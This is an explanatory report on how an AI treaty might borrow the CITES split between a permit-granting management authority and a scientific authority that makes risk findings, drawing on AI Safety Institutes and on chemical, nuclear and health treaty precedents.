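# National management and scientific authorities under an AI treaty, and the role of AI Safety Institutes

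## What national treaty authorities and AI Safety Institutes are

A national treaty authority is a domestic body, usually a ministry or an agency, that a state names to carry out its duties under an international treaty. Treaties need such bodies because they bind states but often concern the conduct of companies and private people, such as a trader who ships reptile skins, a chemical plant, or a firm that trains an AI model. A treaty secretariat ordinarily cannot refuse a firm permission to act, but a government can once its own law gives an office that power. Treaties that cover private conduct therefore tend to oblige each party (a state, or a body such as the European Union, that has agreed to be bound) to pass the necessary law. Some also require each party to formally designate the office that will do the work.

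The first AI convention illustrates this. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 1 obliges each party to adopt "legislative, administrative or other measures" to give the convention effect. Under Article 3, each party must also address the risks that private actors create, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by other suitable measures. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces two of these declarations. The EU declared in May 2026 that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024. Ukraine had declared a year earlier that it would take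 "other appropriate measures", without naming any. Any duty the convention creates for a company selling an AI system in the EU will therefore come through the AI Act.

Some treaties divide the domestic work between two offices. The model case is the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, or CITES (1973), which requires each party to designate at least one management authority and at least one scientific authority. The management authority grants or refuses permits, keeps records and deals with other parties. It may grant a permit only after the scientific authority has made a non-detriment finding, meaning advice that the trade will not harm the survival of the species.

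Many towns handle building permits in roughly this way. The planning office issues the permit for a new cinema, but only after a fire officer has studied the drawings and reported that a full audience could get out in time. The planning clerk does not need expertise in fire safety, and the fire officer has no say in whether the town needs a cinema.

In an AI version of the scheme, a covered activity would be one the treaty allows only with a permit, such as a very large training run or the release of a new model. A management authority would handle the application. A scientific authority would first have to produce a risk finding, its conclusion on whether the model's risk is acceptable. Producing that finding requires people who can test advanced AI systems, and several governments have been hiring them since 2023.

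### The institutes and the AI summits

An AI Safety Institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The first two came out of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team of specialists, into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Until then, the companies that built the strongest models had done most of the testing themselves, and few governments had staff who could check the results.

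At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, listed institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. South Korea had also opened one. The summits also produced a shared scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British institute published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries.

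The two oldest institutes have dropped the name "AI Safety Institute", though it is still the generic term for these bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Most of these institutes advise and test, but have no power to license or stop AI systems.

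### Thresholds, evaluations and safety cases

A compute threshold is one of three technical tools that recur in almost every proposal for an AI treaty. It sets an amount of training computation above which treaty duties apply, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps inside a chip. Because more training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and the chips come from a small number of suppliers, regulators can use a threshold as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine, but not for determining which are dangerous.

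Governments and treaty proposals have set different compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, so the proposals differ greatly in how many developers would need permission. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so most drafts provide for regular revision.

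An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might give the model a copy of a real computer network and see whether it can break in, or ask it to correct the errors in a laboratory procedure. In many treaty proposals, the results determine whether a developer may continue to train a model or release it, so these proposals rely heavily on a young science. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a model might do. The British institute itself wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, which is a problem for a permit scheme because someone must decide whether to grant each permit.

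A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a set limit. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write them for their regulators. The evidence can include evaluation results and an account of how the developer monitors the model and protects it from theft. Where the law requires a safety case, the developer must first argue that the model is safe, whereas a government that relies on its own tests alone may have to prove that a model is dangerous before it can act.

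### AI treaties in December 2026

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty with general legal rules on AI adopted so far, and it is not yet in force. Drafting took two years and involved the organisation's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican, and ministers adopted the text in May 2024 (TRT World, *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*). When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

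Ratification, the step by which a signatory agrees to be bound, has gone much more slowly. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026. By late September it was still the only signatory to have ratified, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month period that starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified by the end of September, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

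In the meantime a signature has some legal weight, because the general law of treaties obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify. Portfolio drew on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mostly signals where governments stand. The newspaper offered two explanations for the delay. The first is that ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new domestic legislation. The second is that entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of members that would interpret the convention and oversee its application, and governments that regard AI as a matter of industrial strategy and national security may not be in a hurry to create one.

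Even in force, the convention would not cover much of the most advanced AI work. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. The EU's later declaration addresses part of this concern, but only for the EU's own market. The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On a plain reading, this last exclusion covers most large training runs, which the proposals with compute thresholds are meant to control.

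A second, quite different AI treaty is the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's foreign minister signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that 29 states signed that day, none of them from the G7 or the EU. The number of founding members has since risen to 38, and China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

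It is less clear whether this agreement is in force. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, says it entered into force on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian government decree that accepted the agreement, and may have confused the two. It describes the organisation's work as exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, and joint research and teaching, none of which resembles issuing permits.

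Most other international commitments on AI are voluntary. At Bletchley, 28 countries (including China) and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that governments should work together to understand the risks. The principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers are also voluntary, so a government or company that ignores them breaks no treaty. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which so far is only a channel for talks.

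The strictest texts are drafts that no state has adopted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would go further and prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under present conditions.

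No known AI treaty, whether in force, awaiting ratification or in draft, requires its parties to designate a management authority and a scientific authority by name. The Council of Europe's convention requires parties to set up or designate bodies that oversee compliance, but it does not separate permits from scientific advice.

The closest proposal to the CITES system is the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend at the end of their review. A network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could demand safety cases. According to the forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which summarises the plan, if an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the states concerned would have to make sure that its development paused. Cloud companies would report their customers' use of computation to "a designated authority". The plan includes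 most of the role of a CITES scientific authority and the record-keeping half of a management authority's role, but it has no permit. Under CITES, a trader may not export a protected species until the authorities have agreed, whereas under this plan a developer that passed its audits could continue until an institute objected.

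## How the endangered species treaty separates permits from scientific advice

CITES requires permits only for species on its lists, called appendices, and only when a specimen enters or leaves a country. A specimen can be an animal or plant, alive or dead, or a recognisable part of one, such as a skin or a tusk. In January 2026 the lists held 6,610 animal species and 34,310 plant species, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*.

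Appendix I contains species threatened with extinction, and parties may authorise trade in them only in exceptional circumstances. Appendix II contains species that could become threatened if trade went unregulated. It also includes some safer species, usually because a customs officer could not tell them from the vulnerable ones. A country can add a species it protects at home to Appendix III to get other countries' help in controlling the trade.

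The parties change Appendices I and II by a two-thirds vote, normally at a Conference of the Parties, and any party that objects to a change may opt out of it for that species. At the conference in Samarkand in late 2025 they adopted 38 of 51 proposals, by the count of the Oxford conservation scientist Dan Challender (2025), in *How can we effectively regulate international trade in wild species?*

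### One shipment, from application to border

Article IX of the Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973) is only a few lines long. It requires states to designate the two authorities, and a joining state must also give the name and address of the management authority that will deal with other parties. It does not specify who may serve as a scientific authority, what expertise its staff need, or whether the two authorities may share an office.

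Articles III and IV divide the work by setting out what each authority must find before a permit can be granted. Suppose a dealer in Malaysia wants to send 500 skins of the reticulated python, an Appendix II species, to a handbag maker in Japan. The dealer applies to Malaysia's management authority, which needs a non-detriment finding from the country's scientific authority. The management authority must also be satisfied that nobody broke Malaysian wildlife law to obtain the skins. If the pythons were alive, the management authority would also have to check that they would be packed and transported in a way that minimized the risk of injury or cruel treatment.

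A favourable finding does not oblige the management authority to grant the permit, since the skins might still come from poachers. The CITES parties acknowledged in *Resolution Conf. 18.6*, a 2019 text on the management authority's job, that the authority may also attach conditions to a permit, or revoke or modify one it has already issued.

The permit covers a single consignment, lasts six months and carries a control number. Japan may let the skins in only if the importer presents the permit. Japan's management authority then cancels the permit and keeps it, so nobody can reuse it. Japan's scientific authority has no part in the decision. Both countries record the trade and send the figures to the CITES secretariat every year, which makes it possible to total the world trade in each species, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025) explains.

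Malaysia's scientific authority still has duties after the skins are exported. Article IV requires it to monitor both the permits granted and the actual exports. If it concludes that exports are too high to keep the species well above the level at which it might qualify for Appendix I, it must advise the management authority on how to limit permits. Article IV does not expressly oblige the management authority to follow that advice. In practice, the scientific authority can do more than advise, because future permits also depend on its findings and it can decline to make them.

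### The second scientific opinion for Appendix I

For an Appendix I species, the importing state must also grant a permit, and its scientific authority must advise on it. Suppose a zoo in Canada wants a wild orangutan from Indonesia. Canada's scientific authority must advise that the purpose of the import will not harm the species, and must be satisfied that the zoo can house and care for the animal. Canada's management authority must be satisfied that the use is not primarily commercial, so it could not permit imports for the handbag trade. Indonesia's management authority may grant an export permit only after Canada has granted the import permit and Indonesia's own scientific authority has made a non-detriment finding.

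| Appendix | Exporting state's scientific authority | Exporting state's management authority | Importing state's scientific authority | Importing state's management authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Export will not harm the species' survival | Specimen is legal; live animals will travel safely; an import permit exists | Purpose of the import will not harm the species; recipient can care for a live specimen | Use is not primarily commercial |
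| II | Export will not harm the species' survival | Specimen is legal; live animals will travel safely | No finding | No finding |
| III (exports from the state that listed the species) | No finding | Specimen is legal; live animals will travel safely | No finding | No finding |

The extra opinion protects Appendix I species against a careless or corrupt exporting state, because the importing state can stop the trade on its own. For Appendix II species, an importing state that follows only the treaty's minimum rules relies entirely on the exporter's scientists. Article XIV lets parties adopt stricter rules, and the EU has done so. Its wildlife trade regulation also requires an import permit and a scientific opinion from the importing country for most Appendix II species. Safari Club International's *An Endangered Treaty* (2026) describes the regulation as directly binding in every member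 state.

CITES makes an important exception for animals bred in captivity. Under Article VII, if the exporting state's management authority certifies that an animal was bred in captivity, the certificate replaces the usual permits and the non-detriment finding they require. This is sensible because exporting a farmed animal does not reduce the wild population. However, the exception gives dishonest dealers a strong reason to catch wild animals and register them as farmed.

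### How scientists make a non-detriment finding

The treaty's test is that the export "will not be detrimental to the survival of that species", and each scientific authority chooses how to assess this. The parties later agreed on non-binding principles for applying the test, set out in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 16.7 (Rev. CoP17)*. They described a finding as the result of a science-based assessment and accepted that listed species vary too much for a single method.

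For the pythons, Malaysia's scientists would first confirm that the skins come from the species named in the application. They would then gather what they could about how fast the snakes breed, where they live, and whether their numbers are rising or falling. They would estimate how many snakes people already take in total, including through illegal hunting, and weigh that number against how vulnerable the species is. Their sources could include field surveys, published research, trade records and the knowledge of local hunters.

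A single shipment of 500 skins would rarely endanger a widespread snake, but a hundred dealers each shipping 500 could. Under a note in the CITES resolution, the assessment normally considers whether the whole harvest is sustainable. Many countries therefore set an annual export quota and count individual applications against it. The parties recommend basing the quota on a non-detriment finding.

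Under the resolution, the data requirements should be proportionate to the species' vulnerability, so a common, fast-breeding snake would need less study than a slow-breeding tortoise found on one island. The parties also treated monitoring as an important part of the process. A scientific authority can approve a cautious harvest, watch what happens to the population, and change its advice the next year.

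Courts have also considered how much evidence is enough. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Endangered Species Scientific Authority* (1981), a US appeals court held that officials needed reliable population estimates before they could approve exports of bobcat pelts. Congress overrode the decision the following year by amending the Endangered Species Act so that officials must use the best available biological information but need not estimate population size.

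Outsiders often cannot tell how thorough a finding was. The parties only encouraged one another to keep written records of their reasoning and send them to the secretariat for publication where possible. An importing country may therefore receive a valid permit without seeing the science behind it.

The method is also still changing. In a December 2025 decision, CITES's *Non-detriment findings* (2025), the parties asked the treaty's two expert bodies, the Animals and Plants Committees, to advise on changes to the detailed guidance and, if necessary, propose a way to update it regularly.

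### How independent the scientific authority is

The treaty text does not require the scientific authority to be independent. CITES's 1997 resolution *Designation and role of the Scientific Authorities* added that idea, recommending that all parties designate scientific authorities "independent from Management Authorities". The parties also recommended that other countries in the treaty stop accepting a country's export permits if it has failed to name a scientific authority for longer than the interval between two regular conferences.

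The same resolution gives scientific authorities duties beyond individual permits. They should advise on whether a breeding facility's animals are in fact captive-bred, which partly guards against abuse of the exception for such animals. They should also gather data for proposals to change the appendices, and advise their own government's delegation on other countries' proposals. Countries that cannot afford all this may ask another party's scientific authority for help, or support a shared scientific institution with their neighbours.

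In 2019 the parties returned to the subject in their resolution on management authorities, agreeing that each party should separate the functions of the two authorities. This is a weaker demand than independence, because two teams with separate functions can still report to the same director.

In the United States, the Endangered Species Act designates the Secretary of the Interior as both the management authority and the scientific authority, and has the Fish and Wildlife Service carry out both jobs. Within the service, the Division of Scientific Authority has reviewed whether permits would harm the species, monitored trade and recommended species for listing, while other staff issued the permits. Scientists and permit officers can easily talk to each other, but the scientists' budget and careers depend on an agency that has to deal with exporters who want their permits quickly.

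Britain uses separate organisations for permits and scientific advice. The Animal and Plant Health Agency, part of the environment ministry, issues the permits. The Joint Nature Conservation Committee advises on animals, and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew advises on plants. Both advisers depend on public money, so the government has some influence over them, but a permit official cannot give their scientists orders.

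A country can also divide the scientific work by subject. Guinea recently designated a fisheries centre as an additional scientific authority for marine species, according to *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025), a report by the CITES secretariat. According to the same report, Belize only had to formally designate a scientific authority for its law to receive the secretariat's top grade, but the secretariat had heard nothing from Belize on the matter since August 2023.

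### How the treaty checks its members

The secretariat reviews each party's legislation through the National Legislation Project, which the parties set up in 1992. The law must provide for designating both authorities, prohibit trade that violates the treaty, penalise that trade, and allow officials to confiscate illegal specimens. InforMEA's *Percentage of Parties with legislation in Category 1 under CITES NLP [BIP]* matches these four requirements to articles of the treaty. Laws that generally meet all four go into Category 1, those that meet some go into Category 2, and those that generally meet none go into Category 3.

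In December 2024 the CITES secretariat counted 117 of the 185 parties (63 percent) in Category 1, 47 in Category 2 and 20 in Category 3. One had joined too recently to be graded. A table from CITES (2025), updated in February 2025, lists 118 parties in Category 1, including Uganda, which had still been finishing its draft law two months earlier. The Outdoor Wire (2026) reported in April 2026 that Zambia had joined them, which would make at least 119 if no others had left the category. About a third of the parties still lacked the laws to carry out CITES fully, half a century after it took effect.

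When a government makes no progress, the Standing Committee, a smaller group of parties that runs the treaty's business between conferences, can issue formal warnings. It can then recommend that all parties suspend trade in listed species with that country. The recommendation normally takes effect after 60 days, unless the government adopts the necessary law or takes substantial steps towards adopting it.

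The threat of suspension has worked better in some countries than in others. After the committee agreed to a suspension against the Republic of the Congo in November 2023, the government sent the secretariat a new draft law within weeks and revised it three times by early 2024, so the suspension never took effect. Mongolia twice avoided suspension by sending reports, but the secretariat concluded that it seemed to be sending them only to avoid the penalty. Djibouti and Somalia have been under suspension since 2004 and had not passed adequate laws by the end of 2024. A country that exports few listed species loses little from a suspension, which may explain some of these long delays.

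The Review of Significant Trade examines the findings themselves for Appendix II species, for which the importing state usually has no scientific role. The Animals and Plants Committees use trade records to identify countries exporting a species in worrying numbers. The secretariat then asks each government how it concluded that the trade was safe. If the answer is inadequate, the committee can recommend a lower quota or a field study, with a deadline. If the government does not comply, the Standing Committee may recommend that other parties stop importing that species from it.

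Better evidence can also help a country avoid a trade suspension. In July 2026 the Animals Committee advised against suspending Ghana's trade in chameleons and emperor scorpions after Ghana submitted scientific assessments, according to ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026). Outside groups can follow this work closely. Stroud, who attended the meeting for the campaign group Born Free USA, wrote in *Sweating for Wildlife at the 34th Meeting of the CITES Animals Committee* (2026) that about 500 people from governments and non-governmental organisations had registered.

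A third procedure, under Article XIII, applies when the secretariat believes that trade is harming a listed species or that a party is not carrying out the convention. The secretariat writes to the party's management authority, which must reply with the relevant facts as far as its national law permits. An inquiry can follow only if the party wants one, and only people authorised by the party can carry it out.

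Cases of non-compliance can therefore turn into long negotiations. In 2023 Mexico agreed to a plan with 101 milestones to stop illegal fishing of the totoaba, a large fish. Poachers catch it with nets that also kill the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. In November 2026 Mexico asked the Standing Committee to accept the last nine milestones as met. The committee declined and told Mexico to report again before the committee's 2027 meeting, according to Excélsior's *Batean a México por no proteger a la vaquita marina*. But it removed from its draft an explicit instruction to decide on further measures at that meeting.

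### Good laws and weak findings

A Category 1 grade shows that a country has the required law on paper, but not that its scientists do careful work or that officials wait for their advice. Cambodia, one of the most troubling recent cases, was in Category 1 in February 2025.

Cambodia exported more than 182,000 long-tailed macaques between 2020 and 2024, according to trade data in UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports*, which summarises reporting by the environmental news site Mongabay. Laboratories use the monkeys in medical research. The CITES secretariat found in October 2026 that Cambodia was still catching wild macaques to restock its breeding farms, without studying the size of the wild population or how the captures affected it. When the secretariat asked for copies of all the export permits, Cambodia sent five samples. In the secretariat's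 view, Cambodia had also not updated its 2006 legislation to match the convention, which suggests that its Category 1 grade is too high.

The case centers on the exception for captive-bred animals. A five-year investigation by the US Fish and Wildlife Service found substantial evidence that Cambodian farms may have registered wild monkeys as captive-bred, although the people accused were not convicted. The secretariat could neither confirm nor rule out fraud. Cambodia's agriculture ministry replied that unsubstantiated claims were not facts and that it was cooperating with CITES.

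Laos reached Category 1 while under a trade suspension. The Standing Committee imposed it in 2023 over wildlife trafficking and poorly regulated bear and tiger farms, and lifted it on 4 November 2026, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos*. Before Laos can resume exports of live captive-bred macaques, it must introduce annual quotas, reliable identification of each animal and inspections before export. The National University of Laos estimated the country's long-tailed macaque population at 30,586, but Mark Jones of the charity Born Free cited field data suggesting that only a few hundred may remain. If the lower figure is right, a scientific authority that relied on the higher one could approve exports that would wipe out the population.

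These cases came to light because something had gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how good the average finding is. Challender and colleagues at Oxford examined the broader question of whether CITES prevents trade from overexploiting species, and concluded that it is less effective than it could be. Even a careful finding cannot fix a badly chosen rule. Challender warned that stricter controls can backfire by signalling to buyers that a species is scarce, which makes it more profitable to hunt, or by pushing hunters towards other species and places.

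### What would carry over to AI, and what would not

None of the CITES texts concerns AI, so any parallel is an inference from how the wildlife system works. The most useful part to borrow is the order of decisions, in which the risk finding comes before the permit. That order would give technical staff a veto without asking them to handle trade policy or law, and the management authority could still refuse a permit on other grounds.

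Several smaller features of CITES would also transfer well to an AI treaty. An AI scientific authority could demand more evidence for more dangerous models, much as CITES scientists should for more vulnerable species. It could keep monitoring after a permit was granted, and countries without enough specialists could share an institution. A treaty secretariat could also grade national AI laws against a short list of requirements, although the Cambodian case suggests it would also need to examine some of the findings.

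The CITES species lists are much harder to copy. A python species stays the same for thousands of years, so governments can name it in an appendix and leave it there. AI developers release new models several times a year, and nobody can list a model before it exists. The next CITES conference is due in 2028, and a list of dangerous models drawn up today would be badly out of date by then. An AI treaty would have to describe covered activities by their features, as proposals with compute thresholds do, and let experts revise the description between conferences.

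The border check would also work poorly for AI. Officials can hold 500 python skins in a warehouse, count them and cancel the permit. The weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces, which determine how it behaves) are a computer file, and someone can send a copy abroad in hours without customs officers seeing it. The recipient can then make a thousand more copies, so a permit for one consignment would do little to control how many exist.

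The riskiest AI activity might also never cross a border. CITES regulates international trade, and its permit rules do not apply to a hunter who kills a protected animal and sells it in the same country. Similarly, an AI company could train a dangerous model in its own country and use it only inside the company. A treaty modelled closely on CITES would not cover that work unless its drafters added permits for domestic training or use. Governments are likely to resist such permits more strongly than checks on exports.

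Without a border crossing, other countries would also lose much of their power to enforce the rules. CITES can punish a careless exporter because buyers abroad can refuse its goods. If a country's companies used powerful models only at home, other countries would have no shipments to refuse. They would need another form of pressure, such as limiting that country's access to foreign markets or advanced chips.

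Mistakes are also easier to correct in wildlife trade. If a quota proves too high, a scientific authority can lower it the next year, and most populations recover if the authority acts in time. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad finding, but once the company has published the weights, no authority can get every copy back. The finding would therefore have to come before publication and leave a wider margin for error.

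Of all the parts of AI, chips most resemble the goods CITES was designed to regulate, because they are physical objects that customs officers can inspect at the border. A permit system for chips could help governments track where large amounts of computing power go, but someone would still have to examine the models that developers train on those chips.

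## What an AI treaty would oblige each state to set up

CITES requires each state to designate national authorities, and treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear energy, genetically modified organisms and epidemics contain fuller versions of this duty. Like the drafters of those treaties, the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide which office acts for the state, what it may order a company to do, who pays for it and when it must be ready.

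The simplest duty is to name a contact point, an office that receives letters from the treaty's secretariat and passes them to the right ministry. Most treaties provide for one, according to InforMEA's *national focal points*, a glossary entry in a United Nations database of environmental agreements. The office costs a government little and needs no power over anyone.

### Naming the office and notifying other governments

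The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires its members to monitor the civilian chemical industry. Article VII obliges each state to "designate or establish a National Authority". This office handles contact with other members and with the treaty's body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. When the convention takes effect for a state, that state must tell the OPCW which office it has chosen.

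The words "designate or establish" let a government give the job to an existing office or create a new one. OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008) describes a wide range of arrangements. Most states chose a committee of ministries, usually chaired by the foreign ministry. France divided the work among five ministers. Portugal made its foreign ministry the National Authority and placed the secretariat in a research institute that provides technical support. This looks most like the CITES pairing, although the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the ministry to wait for the institute's opinion. In the United States, a statute reproduced by FindLaw directs the president to designate the State Department.

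Article 19 of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on moving genetically modified organisms across borders, requires each state to name one focal point for contact with the secretariat and one or more "competent national authorities" with power to act for the state. The same office may do both jobs. A state that names several authorities must explain what each is responsible for, including which types of organism it handles. The secretariat then sends the names to the other parties.

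Because the competent authority can act for the state, an exporter whose shipment of modified maize seed it approves can treat the country as having approved it, without asking whether another ministry agrees. The Rotterdam Convention's *Designated National Authorities* sets out a very similar rule for trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and also requires governments to report any later change to an authority's name or address. An AI developer ready to release a model would need the same certainty about whose decision counts.

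### The nuclear duty to keep a working system

Nuclear safeguards start from a different kind of duty, which is to account for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, under agreements that follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. As the IAEA has described it, the idea behind the model was that a national organisation in each state would lay the foundations for the international checks. Iran's agreement, for example, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/214, binds the government to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" that the agreement covers.

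The clause requires the government to know how much nuclear material it has and where, and to be able to produce the records, but it does not name an office to do this. IAEA inspectors then take their own measurements and compare them with those records. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to consider how effective the national system is, and how independent it is of the plants' operators, when deciding how often to inspect. Governments therefore have a reason to spend money on a good system, because it may reduce the number of inspections.

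Each state still needs people to run its safeguards system, and the IAEA has since taken on the task of ensuring that states have competent safeguards authorities. A state can also keep careful accounts of some material and hide the rest. In 2005, for example, the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to declare nuclear material and activities.

An AI treaty could use the same approach for computing power. Each state would have to keep an accurate register of its large data centres and the biggest training runs inside them. Outside inspectors could compare the register with chip sales or electricity use. As with permits for chips, the treaty would still need a clause specifying who makes the risk finding for each model.

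### Legal powers, money and distance from the industry

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, has the strongest wording on what a national body needs. Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Article 7 sets out much of that authority by requiring national law to ban running a nuclear plant without a licence, and to provide for inspecting plants and for suspending or withdrawing licences.

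Article 8 also requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Such a clause can achieve little when nobody enforces it, as happened in Japan. Japan had belonged to the convention for well over a decade when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, yet its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The government moved regulation to a new, more independent authority only in 2012.

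The chemical weapons regime does not require this separation from industry. The OPCW's model decree gives the national chemical industry association a seat on the National Authority's board, alongside the ministries of trade and industry. This is reasonable because the treaty's main task is to ban weapons that ordinary chemical companies have no wish to make, and because the association knows where the factories are. It would be a poor arrangement for AI permits, because the developers on the board would be voting on the rules for their own products.

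The decree is more useful on powers and money. It lets the authority's secretariat require any person or company to hand over relevant information, and it offers governments optional wording under which the secretariat can also issue licences and send inspectors to factories. The money comes from the state budget, fees and grants by international organisations. The convention does not set a minimum budget, so a government can meet its treaty duty with a single official and almost no resources.

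The experience of the World Health Organization (WHO) shows that a national office needs powers as well as a title. The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on disease outbreaks for 196 states, have long required each state to keep a focal point, which WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* describes as accessible at all times. Nearly every state named one. However, *Considerations for the Establishment of National IHR Authorities* (2025), a brief from the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, reports that many focal points could not get data from other parts of government and lacked the authority to report outbreaks to WHO. Such a focal point may know about a dangerous new virus but have to wait for a minister's permission to report it.

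After the COVID-19 pandemic, a review committee called for more senior focal points and a national authority responsible for the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a whole. Governments amended the regulations in 2024 to require a "National IHR Authority", which coordinates all the ministries involved. The amended Article 4, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, lets each state use "one or two entities" as its focal point and authority, and leaves the rest to national law.

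Resolve to Save Lives advised governments to give the new authority its own budget line and to consider having the head of government sign the legal instrument that creates it, so that other ministries take it seriously. A short decree is the quickest way to set up the authority. Amending the public health law takes longer, but the amendment can also settle the authority's funding, staffing and right to information from other ministries.

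### Deadlines and reports

The chemical weapons, biosafety and hazardous chemicals treaties all tie the deadline for notifying the secretariat to the day the treaty takes effect for each state. A fixed date is easy to check, but states still miss it. The amended health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025 for most members, and WHO lists 182 of the 196 as bound by the new text. A government that could not adjust its laws in time could ask for another 12 months. WHO asked governments to name their new authorities in a circular that November, *nomination of technical focal points* (2025). It repeated the request to those that still had not done so in a mid-2026 circular, *first meeting of the state parties committee*.

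Reporting duties let other members check whether the office does any work. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to report on its own performance at least once every three years, for review at a meeting of the parties. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must inform the OPCW of the laws they have passed to implement it and send annual declarations about listed chemicals. Some governments also report to their own public, as the UK does in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

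### How well states complied

By the end of July 2025, all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention except Somalia had named a National Authority, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

Far fewer had passed the necessary laws. The OPCW checks whether each country has the basic measures that even a state without a chemical industry needs. These include a ban on the activities the convention prohibits, penalties for breaking it, controls on listed chemicals, and rules that also bind the country's citizens abroad.

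| Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Law covers all the basic measures | 107 | 130 |
| Law covers some of them | 35 | 36 |
| No law adopted or reported | 47 | 27 |

A third of the members still lacked complete legislation 28 years after the convention took effect. Only two more countries completed theirs between 2024 and 2025. At the average pace since 2013, the remaining 63 would need more than thirty years to do the same.

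The true position may be worse, because the figures come from governments' own reports. In 2025 the OPCW received 136 replies to its request for updates, only nine of them from the 27 countries with no reported law. When a government did not reply, the OPCW generally kept the country's previous grade. Some governments told the OPCW that they lacked a full overview of their own laws on the subject, partly because ministries do not always tell the National Authority when they change a rule. Of the 27 countries, 25 said they had a draft law, but some drafts had been stalled for years.

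Members have been even slower to keep their laws up to date. In November 2019 they added new nerve agents to the most tightly controlled list of chemicals, including the novichok group used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury. The change bound every member from June 2020. Five years later, only 82 countries had put it into effect in national law. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW.

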